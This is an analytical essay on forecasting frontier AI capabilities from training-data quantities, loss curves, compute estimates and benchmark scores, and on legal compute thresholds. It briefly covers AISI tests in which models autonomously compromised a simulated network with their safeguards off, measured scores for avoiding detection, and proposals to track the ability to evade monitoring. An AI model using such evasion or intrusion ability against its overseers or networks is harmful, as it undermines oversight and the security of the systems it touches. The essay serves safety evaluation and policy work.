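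Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet score 130, 132.9 and 140.5, though all three have a loss of 0.279 on the company's own test text. That loss isn't comparable with OpenAI's. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower limit on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A forecaster worried about dangerous abilities mainly needs the upper limit.

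thezvi points out that OpenAI's loss changed little over the longer period from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and infers that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training. Epoch AI's scores for those two models are 126.2 and 153.3. The loss comparison may be slightly off because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 isn't affected, because both use the same tokenizer.

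The timing of the change may also differ between developers. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in a comment thread begun in 2024 (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*), notes that OpenAI's best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning later, though many people credit its change to coding agents that speed up AI research. If nostalgebraist is right, a formula fitted to both companies' models from before 2024 would have failed at a different time for each, and no one could have predicted either failure from pretraining data figures.

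Pretraining has since become important again, which has shifted the relationship between loss and benchmark scores in the opposite direction. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026, but 机器之心 reports that they saw no comparable acceleration in ECI.

### The best score a given budget can reach

One response to this problem is to estimate the highest score a model could reach with good post-training, given its pretraining compute, instead of predicting its actual score. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with about 5,000 existing results for open-weight models and more than 2,000 new ones. Many of the models share a pretrained base and differ only in their post-training.

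For each benchmark, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute should fall on or below. They used 98% instead of the single best score because a few results are always unusually high. The table shows each estimated ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP and whether it moved between successive periods up to March 2025.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP | Change over time |
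|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 82.8% | some early movement |
| BBH | varied reasoning problems | 70.0% | stable |
| MMLU-Pro | academic knowledge | 56.3% | stable |
| MATH Level 5 | the hardest competition mathematics | 53.9% | rose |
| MUSR | reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | stable |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42.4% | stable |

Zhang and colleagues checked for stability by fitting the curves to models from one period and counting how many models from the next period fell below them. On the four stable benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This test is good at detecting a ceiling that is too low but not one that is too high, because a ceiling far above every score would still miss the target by only two points, with 100% of models below it. The researchers therefore also used a measure that penalises the distance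 between each score and the curve, and it was stable for the same four benchmarks.

They then evaluated 2,400 more models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old ceilings mostly held, except in mathematics, where the ceiling rose mainly for models with a lot of pretraining compute. This suggests that newer post-training methods improve strong base models more than weak ones.

In a separate fit by model size and date, the estimated ceiling for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 over the period covered by the data, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Training a model of that size on about 13 trillion tokens would use 10²⁴ FLOP, so the 53.9% in the table is already out of date for mathematics.

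Models that have only been pretrained score close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. Models mostly have to learn facts during pretraining, while post-training can greatly improve how they work through problems. An estimate of pretraining compute should therefore predict scores on knowledge tests better than scores on mathematics tests.

Even for the ceilings, knowing a model's compute improves predictions only modestly. Zhang and colleagues compared their curves with a crude alternative that gave every model the same ceiling on a benchmark, whatever its compute. On models from later periods, the share below the ceiling was off by an average of 3.6 percentage points with the single ceiling and 2.2 with the curves. The curves also improved the measure based on distance by about a fifth. A forecaster with a published token count would also need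 to know the model's size to get even that improvement.

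## Combining data quantities with other public signals

A token count is worth adding to a forecast only if it makes the forecast more accurate than it would be with other public information alone. Outsiders know when the developer released a frontier model, what it costs to use and how the company's earlier models scored, and they can estimate how much computing power the company has. Since November 2026 they have also had pretraining losses for some OpenAI and Anthropic models.

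### Release dates and earlier scores

A model's release date lets forecasters estimate its capabilities from the trend across the whole field. Outsiders learn the exact date only on release day, though announcements and leaks often give some notice. Ho and colleagues based their main forecast on this trend. Scores of record-setting models had been rising by 0.55 units a year, so the researchers expected the best model of October 2028 to score about 4.4 on their original scale, where GPT-5 scores 2.65.

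To show what a score like that might mean in practice, they related the scale to METR's time horizon. They fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that had both measurements and checked it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

C is capability, and the fit had an R² of 0.85. The formula puts GPT-5's time horizon at about three hours. Ho and colleagues forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval is wide partly because the formula is exponential, so an error of 0.1 in C changes the predicted task length by about 45%.

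Such forecasts go wrong when the trend changes. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models, because developers had begun to release reasoning models. They chose that date as the worst case. They also built an alarm to detect changes in the slope of the scores. In simulations, it detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months. But it also went off in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed, so an alarm is little more than a reason to investigate further.

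The developer's earlier scores are available months ahead and reflect lasting strengths, such as Claude's in coding. They can also correct forecasts based on the field's trend, which may be the trend of one company. Anthropic's scores began to rise faster later than OpenAI's did, as nostalgebraist points out, so someone forecasting a Claude model in early 2025 would have done better with Anthropic's slower trend.

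### Scaling laws from other people's models

Outsiders can't train a series of small models using a lab's secret methods, but they can study the models that many developers have already released. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced this approach in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They collected benchmark scores for about 100 public models and found that three underlying abilities explained most of the differences between them, with the first explaining more than the other two combined.

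Within one family of models, such as Meta's Llama 2, each ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

ability = a + b·log(compute)

The constants a and b differ between families because some developers use compute more efficiently than others. An S-shaped curve then converts the abilities into a score on a new benchmark. The method worked well even for some tasks on which small models had seemed to make no progress.

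The constant a limits forecasting because it includes the effects of data quality, model design and everything else that a developer does well. A forecaster can estimate it once a model family has some scores, but can infer very little about it from the token count of a new, untested family.

The Rosetta Stone study by Ho and colleagues reduces the abilities to one and doesn't assume any link between capability and compute when it builds the scale. The researchers add compute afterwards, with

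C = k·ln F + b

where F is training compute in FLOP, k is the return on extra compute, and b measures how good the methods and data are. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with less compute, by a factor of exp(Δb/k). They estimated k from families whose members share the same data and methods, and found three with enough scores:

| Family | k | Yearly fall in the compute needed | 95% interval |
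|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

With the average k of 0.168 and a yearly rise in b of 0.297, the central estimate is exp(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold a year. The plausible range is from no gain to 50-fold. Twelve models from one company are limited evidence for a figure about the whole industry, and Ho and colleagues are themselves suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result. They also assume that better methods help equally at every scale.

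The formula can still be used to estimate roughly how much extra tokens help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the original scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit is about 24 points. Doubling the tokens for a model of fixed size doubles its compute, which should add 0.168 × ln 2, or 0.12 units. That is nearly 3 ECI points, or two and a half months of progress at the frontier. The gain would probably be smaller for a heavily overtrained model, because extra tokens help such a model less than extra parameters do.

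For the two Qwen models, the formula predicted that going from 7 trillion to 18 trillion tokens would add 3.8 points and that fifteen weeks of better methods would add another 2. The actual gain was 4.0. The formula was reasonably close, but so was a prediction based on release date alone, and a single pair of models isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Estimating compute from outside

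If a developer doesn't publish the size of its model and the number of tokens, outsiders can start from the hardware instead:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a training run achieves. DeepSeek reports that pretraining V3 took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, that would be 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Calculating from parameters and tokens gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so utilisation was about 34%. Someone who knew the chip-hours but assumed 50% utilisation would have overestimated the compute by less than half, a small error by the standards of this field.

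For a closed lab, the chip-hours are usually unknown. Suppose a company has a data centre with 100,000 chips of this speed. If it uses all of them for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the run takes 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it uses half of them for 60 days at 30%, the run takes 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The second estimate is a quarter of the first, and they fall on opposite sides of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Hardware is especially useful as an early signal, because building permits, satellite photographs and power contracts can reveal a data centre a year or more before anyone trains a model in it. The power supply also limits the number of chips. Each chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its cooling and networking, so 140 megawatts is enough for about 100,000. But none of this shows how the capacity is divided among the final training run, experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers.

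This may be one reason outsiders overestimate compute. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities. Errors in one direction are worse than random ones because averaging several estimates doesn't remove them. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, overestimating compute fivefold would make the forecast 0.27 units, or about 6 ECI points, too high. If every past estimate for the same company was too high by the same factor, which nobody outside the company can check, b would absorb the error and the forecast would still be right.

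Overestimates of compute also distort the record of past progress. If Claude models used less compute than outsiders believed, Anthropic's methods must have been better than outsiders believed. A fivefold overestimate would mean they were better by almost a year's worth of progress.

Price and speed are clues to the number of active parameters, and customers can see both on release day. To write each token, the chips have to read every active parameter from memory. A server that reads 24 trillion bytes a second, with one byte per parameter, can therefore write 200 tokens a second only if the model has at most 120 billion active parameters. Developers can raise this limit by having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check in a single reading. If three are accepted each time, the limit becomes 360 billion.

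Price is a weaker clue. Anthropic's Mythos cost about five times as much as its previous top model, so some observers guessed it was about five times the size. But sellers change prices without changing models. The news feed alongside overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists two cases from one week of November 2026. Alibaba's Qwen team raised the price of Qwen3.5-27B by a third for input and two-thirds for output, and the price of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model fell by 53% on the marketplace OpenRouter.

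Anyone can download an open-weight model and count its parameters exactly. A published token count is most useful for these models because it supplies the only missing factor in 6ND, the estimate of training compute. Outsiders can't recover the token count from the downloaded file, so they have to rely on the developer's figure.

### A limit on the size of a Claude model

Anthropic ticked the largest text band for Claude Opus 5, which starts at 10 trillion tokens. Suppose that the model saw at least that many and was among those that used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The 6ND rule then limits its active parameters:

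N < 10²⁶ / (6 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.7 trillion

Neither Kaplan's statement nor the filing gives a size, so the limit adds some new information. It rests on several assumptions, the most important being that the model was trained on every token in the corpus at least once. The EU band measures the dataset before training, and a developer may prepare more text than it uses. If the model was trained on only half of a 10-trillion-token corpus, the limit doubles to 3.3 trillion. Repeating data lowers the limit, and two full passes over the corpus would halve it.

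The compute figure and the band also have to cover the same training. If Anthropic built Opus 5 by training an older model further, the band might include the older model's text while the compute figure excluded that model's run, which would make the limit too low. Kaplan also wrote "most", which doesn't have to include Opus 5.

The true limit on active parameters is lower because image tokens, reinforcement learning and the operations that 6ND leaves out also use part of the 10²⁶ FLOP. The calculation doesn't limit the total number of parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, 18 times its active count, and a model with 1.7 trillion active parameters and the same proportions would have about 30 trillion.

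Even if every assumption holds, the band adds almost no information. A model at the limit would have seen only six tokens per parameter, a ratio developers stopped using years ago. If the model was trained on at least 20 tokens per parameter, the compute alone implies that it has fewer than about 910 billion active parameters, which is a tighter limit than the filing provides.

An exact count would narrow the range of sizes a great deal, but it would barely change the forecast. The table divides 10²⁶ FLOP in four ways and applies the original Chinchilla constants:

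| Tokens seen | Active parameters | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 1.67 trillion | 1.813 |
| 20 trillion | 833 billion | 1.803 |
| 40 trillion | 417 billion | 1.799 |
| 80 trillion | 208 billion | 1.800 |

The predicted loss changes by 0.013 nats over an eightfold range of token counts, because the extra text makes up for the smaller model. The refitted constants give a change of 0.010. By contrast, training on 40 trillion tokens with a fifth of the compute would raise the predicted loss by 0.033. These figures extrapolate far beyond DeepMind's experiments, and the third decimal place means little by itself. Still, knowing the compute would help a forecaster more than knowing the token count.

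### OpenAI's loss curve

A published loss makes much of this estimation unnecessary, because it already reflects the model's size, its data and the quality of the methods. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki released OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the company's own code. The main values below come from overfeed.news, and the GPT-4.5 figure comes from 机器之心.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
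|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.4 |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

The perplexities are low because code is much more predictable than ordinary prose. The differences also look small to an outside observer.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined straight lines to the 13 points, leaving out an unreleased internal model that also appears on OpenAI's chart. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The exact ratio depends on how one draws the lines. In a later update, METR put it between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news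 report.

Going from 0.76 to the range that Pachocki mentions would take about three years at the old rate and about half a year at the new one. A forecaster who knew when a model would reach 0.70 would still have to work out what it could do. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reproduces Pachocki's list of the abilities that came with each level, starting with fluent conversation at 0.99, but Pachocki drew up the list after the abilities had appeared. thezvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

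### Why did the loss start to fall faster?

The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives an explanation that requires nothing new. Many people believe OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model codenamed Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then the company also had far more computing power than its last successful large run had used. Once it had solved the pretraining problems, it could apply the saved-up ideas and the spare compute together, in several steps. The dates fit this explanation, since large runs take three or four months and GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months after Spud.

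If gw is right, the fast phase should end when OpenAI has used up the backlog. Alternatively, AI systems may now do enough of the research to speed it up, in which case the fall could continue or get steeper. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found evidence of such an effect at Anthropic and estimated that models there were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the assessment doesn't cover OpenAI.

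Anthropic's own loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, gives some support to gw. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear. Part of the difference is that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling, as one would expect if OpenAI had been stuck and Anthropic had not. This doesn't rule out that AI helped both companies.

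The bend could also be partly an artefact of the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that newer models train on more code, so they would improve faster on a test made of code than on other text. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer and admits that its sample is small. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of bigger runs from that of better methods, but OpenAI has not published one.

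It is harder to explain why the benchmark scores, including the ECI and METR's own index, show no matching break in early 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's index to track skills relevant to AI research. Three of the same researchers have proposed an explanation, which Techkoll describes. Models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning, and they can write as much as they need on both indexes. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from better use of output in 2024 and 2025, and mainly from pretraining in 2026. Together, the two could then have raised scores steadily even though the loss did not improve steadily. METR presents this as a hypothesis in an unfinished note.

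Epoch AI saw something similar when it studied the earlier acceleration of 2024. Progress sped up on three of its four measures as reasoning models arrived. The exception was WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. A forecaster who relied on that test alone would have missed the change.

### The same months in the EU filings

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 two months before the bend, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra after it. All three filings list the same text and image bands. Between the releases of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the trend line fell by almost 0.06, twice the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. None of the four size bands changed between those two releases.

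Video data did move up a band between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which fall on either side of the bend, but this is unlikely to have caused better predictions on computer code. It also could not have served as a warning, because OpenAI dated the two summaries one day apart, at the end of July 2026.

An exact token count would probably have revealed little of the change. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.9 to 0.76 in under a year, a drop of about 0.14. In the original Chinchilla law, going from 10 trillion tokens to an infinite number lowers the loss by 0.094. The comparison is loose because DeepMind fitted that law to ordinary text and OpenAI measures its loss on code. But it suggests that most of the improvement came from better methods, better data or larger models, none of which a token count measures.

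### What is left for a token count to explain

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov combined the best of these signals in a regression on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's ECI from its release date and the loss of the pretrained model behind it, and got an R² of 0.90. He measured loss on text written after all of the models' data cut-offs and corrected for their tokenizers.

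At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. Scores for the open-weight frontier as a whole rose by 13.3 points a year. About half of the progress therefore came from something other than lower loss, presumably post-training and longer reasoning. Ivanov's work also bears on Ord's objection, because he measured loss separately on code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection, and the results were so closely related that his conclusion hardly changed.

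Suppose someone added the token count as a third predictor, and it had a correlation of 0.3 with what the other two leave unexplained. It would account for 0.3², or 9%, of the remaining variation. R² would rise from 0.90 to 0.909, and the typical error would shrink by less than 5%. With 19 models, a column of random numbers would raise R² to about 0.906 on average, so nobody could tell whether the token count had helped.

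There is also little reason to expect a correlation even that high, because the loss already reflects whatever the tokens contributed to pretraining. A token count might still help show how the model reached its loss, since a small model trained on a lot of text and a large one trained on less can reach the same loss. The small one is cheaper to run, so it can reason for longer on the same budget.

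Ivanov fitted the line to the same 19 models that he used to judge it, so 0.90 doesn't show how well the line forecasts new models. He also had to download the models to measure their loss, which no outsider can do with GPT-6 Astra or Claude. For those, forecasters depend on what the company publishes and when. A developer knows the loss as soon as pretraining ends, before months of further training and testing, so publishing it promptly would give forecasters early warning. OpenAI released figures for 13 models at once, when most of them were already on sale.

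### Objections to loss as a shared measure

Beyond transparency, Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the data but sees three problems with such limits, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out. Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 shows. Developers can change the measured loss by altering how they train or how they format the test. A cap on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

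The first problem matters to forecasters whether or not anyone adopts a limit. Ivanov estimates that capping loss would at most halve the speed of progress. This assumes that his open-weight results carry over to closed models, which he isn't sure of.

The second problem would get worse under a limit. OpenAI now has little reason to make its loss look high, but a company close to the limit would have one. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to every word containing a Z, yet it could be as capable as any other model. Developers would find subtler ways to raise their measured loss.

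Loss can also be misleading when no one has cheated. For example, two models might each answer two questions that have two options. The first gives the right option a 51% probability both times, so it gets both right, with an average loss of 0.67. The second gives the right option 95% and then 40%, so it gets only one right, yet its average loss is lower, at 0.48. Such differences mostly average out over millions of tokens, but a ranking by loss can still put two similar models in the wrong order.

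OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own private code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. A common test set would solve this only if it stayed secret, because developers could otherwise train on it. Someone would also have to run it on models that no company wants to hand over. Anthropic would prefer to track several things together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and says it will share data with OpenAI and others.

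## Predicting dangerous capabilities

Loss and the ECI both average over many subjects, but the thresholds that trigger safeguards each concern one subject, such as computer intrusion or biological weapons. A model can be much stronger or weaker in that subject than it is on average.

### Thresholds in company policies

AI companies define their thresholds by what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of danger it covers. It classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only High, while OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra at Critical.

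Companies often act before they are sure that a model has a dangerous capability. While GPT-6 Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives two earlier cases. Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

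A forecast that a company will announce that its model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold is partly a forecast of how cautious the company will be. Anyone who plans to check such a forecast should decide in advance whether the company's announcement or a particular test result will settle it.

### Quantities in law

Legislators have mostly preferred numbers that a developer can calculate before anyone tests the model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). The provider must then notify the Commission, test the model for systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. It can also argue that its model is an exception.

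The European Commission's *Recital 111* page says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. Under the recital, the compute total includes everything used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. An outsider who estimates compute from pretraining tokens alone could therefore place a model below the legal threshold when it is above it.

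Dataset size has a smaller role in the Act. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. Annex XIII (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the criteria it must consider, including "the quality or size of the data set", the number of parameters, compute, benchmark results and the number of users. The annex doesn't specify how many tokens make a dataset large. It also lists the model's types of input and output, with biological sequences as an example.

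The Commission can get better figures than the public can. Providers must keep technical documentation that covers the number of data points and how they filtered the data, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The AI Office could therefore use exact counts and filter descriptions that outside forecasters will not see.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. But Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations. If his figure counts the same operations as the law does, it suggests that the definition misses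 some very capable models.

President Biden's 2023 executive order also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, above which developers had to report to the government. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, so it depended on the type of data as well as the amount of computation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

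| Rule | Quantity | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | over 10²⁵ FLOP | creates a presumption of systemic risk |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | dataset size or quality, with no figure | helps the Commission decide individual cases |
| California's frontier AI law | over 10²⁶ operations | defines a frontier model |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | over 10²⁶ operations | required reports to the government |
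| US order of 2023, biological sequences (revoked) | over 10²³ operations | required reports to the government |

### Should the rules look at data instead?

Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, argue that regulators have focused on models and neglected data. They consider the compute limits arbitrary. In their list of estimates for well-known models, only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, and none reached 10²⁶. Better methods also keep reducing the computation a task needs. On ImageNet, a test of image recognition, researchers raised accuracy from 81.8% to 84.4% in less than a year with 42% less computation. Small specialised models can also beat large general ones, as when a model with 170 million parameters outlined objects in photographs more accurately than one with 3 billion.

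Gupta and colleagues base their positive case on two ways in which data can make a model dangerous. In retrieval, the model reproduces something sensitive from its training data or from a database it can search. Adding harmless text doesn't dilute this risk much, because models are especially likely to memorise unusual items. In derivation, the model combines harmless pieces into something new. Their example is a model that reads introductory physics and chemistry textbooks and works out how to build a toy rocket. At the other extreme, they suggest that an enormous model trained only on Shakespeare might never be able to reason about chemical weapons.

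These are good arguments for considering what a dataset contains, but much weaker ones for limiting its size, because the objections to compute limits also apply to token limits. Better filters and synthetic data reduce the number of tokens a developer needs, and Microsoft's phi-1 beat a coding model whose dataset was more than a hundred times larger. Gupta and colleagues also concede that nobody has a clear definition of a "data point", and they leave defining it to later work.

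A first filter only has to pick out the models worth testing, and compute does this better than token count because it reflects both the amount of data and the size of the model. A rule based on 10 trillion tokens would flag the three-billion-parameter SmolLM3-3B, whose pretraining took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a fiftieth of the EU's limit. Compute is also expensive, so a high limit spares most small developers, and a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. However, a compute limit can miss a narrow model trained on unusually relevant data, a gap that the lower limit for biological sequences was meant to close.

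### A jump in cyber ability

The clearest recent test of total data quantities comes from cybersecurity. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network's design had been through a security review and that the testers had planted no route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

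GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its cyber test runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). Twelve successes out of twelve are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78% (at 95% confidence), and all the runs used the same network. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

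| Model | Result on Zero Energy | OpenAI's cyber rating | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | not part of this test | below Critical | largest band for all four kinds of data |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | failed every run | High | none found |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | Critical | largest band for all four kinds of data |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | Critical | may share GPT-6 Astra's |

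We can't directly compare the training data before and after the jump, because the AI Accountability Lab found no summary for the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may think it has already covered Sol, since it wrote in the GPT-5.5 filing that the data quantities also apply to later releases "in the model lifecycle". If that filing does cover Sol, the published size bands were the same before and after the jump. Otherwise, there is no official figure for Sol.

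The descriptions of the data are no more helpful. OpenAI's filings for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra don't mention cybersecurity. Both list source code and technical documentation, which nearly every frontier model is trained on. OpenAI's August update on GPT-5.6 describes the training data in similarly general terms.

Tests of individual skills would have given a forecaster only a faint hint. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on separate tasks, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a rise from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws. Scores for avoiding detection hardly moved, from 51% to 52%. Compromising a whole network takes many steps, though, and small improvements multiply. If an attack needed 50 steps in a row, a model that got each one right 90% of the time would finish 0.5% of its attempts,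 and one that managed 99% would finish about 61%. (Real models can go back and try again, so this exaggerates the effect.)

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This appears inconsistent with OpenAI's Critical rating and AISI's result, probably because each tester defines "hardened" differently. A forecaster could have predicted the model's skills correctly and still been judged wrong by one of the three testers.

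OpenAI's announcement that it could not rule out the Critical level was a much better warning than anything in the filings, because it came before release, concerned the right ability, and was based on early tests of the model itself.

### Removing text about biology

Cyber skill draws on ordinary programming, so it is hard to identify which part of a dataset produces it. Some dangerous biological knowledge comes from a much smaller set of documents, and several groups have tried leaving those documents out of training data.

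O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some from the full dataset and some from a filtered version. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords. This cut 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from the final stage. The team deliberately removed too much to avoid missing anything. A gentler version used a classifier to recheck flagged documents from the final stage and removed 5.0%. Screening the text this way took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

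The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, while random guessing should get 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not clearly decline.

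Researchers at Anthropic tried the same idea in 2025 with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a classifier to find harmful documents and pretrained a model from scratch on the rest. On a test of harmful knowledge, where guessing scores 25%, this model scored 30.8%, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on unfiltered data. Filtering removed a third of the advantage over guessing while preserving harmless abilities. The change looks small partly because even the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing.

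Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, was trained on DNA instead of human language and treats each letter of the genetic code as a token. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters. Its developers excluded from the training data viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, including humans, other animals and plants. The model was poor at predicting the sequences of those viruses, and its predictions of how mutations affect their proteins were close to random, although it did well on other forms of life.

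Viral genomes are so short that leaving them out barely changes the total. A coronavirus genome has about 30,000 letters, while the human genome has about 3 billion.

Evo 2 also shows why the lower American limit made sense. Its training took about 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion, or 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 22 times the limit for biological models in the 2023 order, but less than a quarter of the EU's general threshold. On the EU form, 9.3 trillion tokens would fall just inside the middle band, below SmolLM3-3B. (The order never applied to Evo 2, which came out a month after Trump revoked it.)

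### Why a small share can matter so much

A token count measures the whole dataset, whereas a model's knowledge of a rare subject depends on the few documents that discuss it. If only 1,000 documents out of 10 billion explain a certain technique, removing them shrinks the dataset by 0.00001% but eliminates all the training data about that technique.

Loss is nearly as insensitive to filtering. If a subject makes up 0.01% of the test text and filtering raises the model's loss on it by one nat, the average loss rises by 0.0001 nats. A crude filter that removes 8.4% of a 20-trillion-token dataset leaves 18.3 trillion tokens, which is still in the EU's largest band. The original Chinchilla law predicts that the smaller dataset would raise the loss by about 0.002 nats.

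O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the remaining text for the models given filtered data, so that every model in their experiment trained on exactly 550 billion tokens. A forecaster who had only that number would have predicted the same biological knowledge for all of them.

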